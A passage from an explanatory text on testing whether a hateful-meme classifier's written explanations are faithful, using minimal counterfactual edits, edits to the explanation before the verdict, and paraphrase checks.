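Passing the test would not prove much either, because a model could replace an insulting caption with "have a nice day", and almost any classifier would change its verdict, whatever had caused the first one. The test becomes informative when the model has to make the smallest change it expects to work. If the model attributes the verdict to the pairing of "dishwasher" with a woman, replacing only "dishwasher" should change the verdict.

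### Editing the explanation before the verdict

Defenders of written explanations can reply that an explanation is directly testable if the model writes it before the verdict. A tester can stop the model after the explanation, change the text and let the model continue to a verdict. Heatmaps can't be tested this way, because the classifier never uses its heatmap as an input.

Suppose a model gives the frog meme a 0.95 probability of being hateful after explaining that the frog is a far-right symbol. A tester replaces this explanation with a statement that the frog is an ordinary cartoon, and the probability falls only to 0.90. Keeping the new explanation, she then replaces the picture with a frog that has no political history, and the probability falls to 0.05. Changing the explanation accounts for 0.05 of the total fall of 0.90, and changing the picture accounts for the other 0.85. The model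 would seem to have relied on the picture directly, with little influence from its explanation.

To make the edit fair, the tester should remove any stated conclusion from the explanation and change only the reason. Otherwise, if the explanation ends with "so this meme is hateful", the model may copy that conclusion into its verdict. The tester should also try a paraphrase, which should not change the verdict. If it does, the model is responding to particular words rather than to their meaning.

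A verdict can stay the same after the explanation is edited even if the original explanation was faithful. If the new text describes a crowd and the picture shows a tumbleweed, a good model should detect the error and disregard the text. Edited explanations can be as unnatural for a model as photographs with grey holes. Using explanations that the model might have written itself, such as another of its 16 samples, would reduce this problem.

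A model can pass this test even when its explanation omits the original cause of the verdict. Suppose the word "Islamic" in a harmless caption about goat meat leads a model to write that the caption dehumanises Muslims, and this sentence then leads it to the verdict "hateful". Editing the sentence would change the verdict, so the explanation would have driven the decision, but the edit would not reveal that one word had produced the explanation. To discover that, the tester would have to replace "Islamic" in the caption and check whether the model still wrote the same reason.
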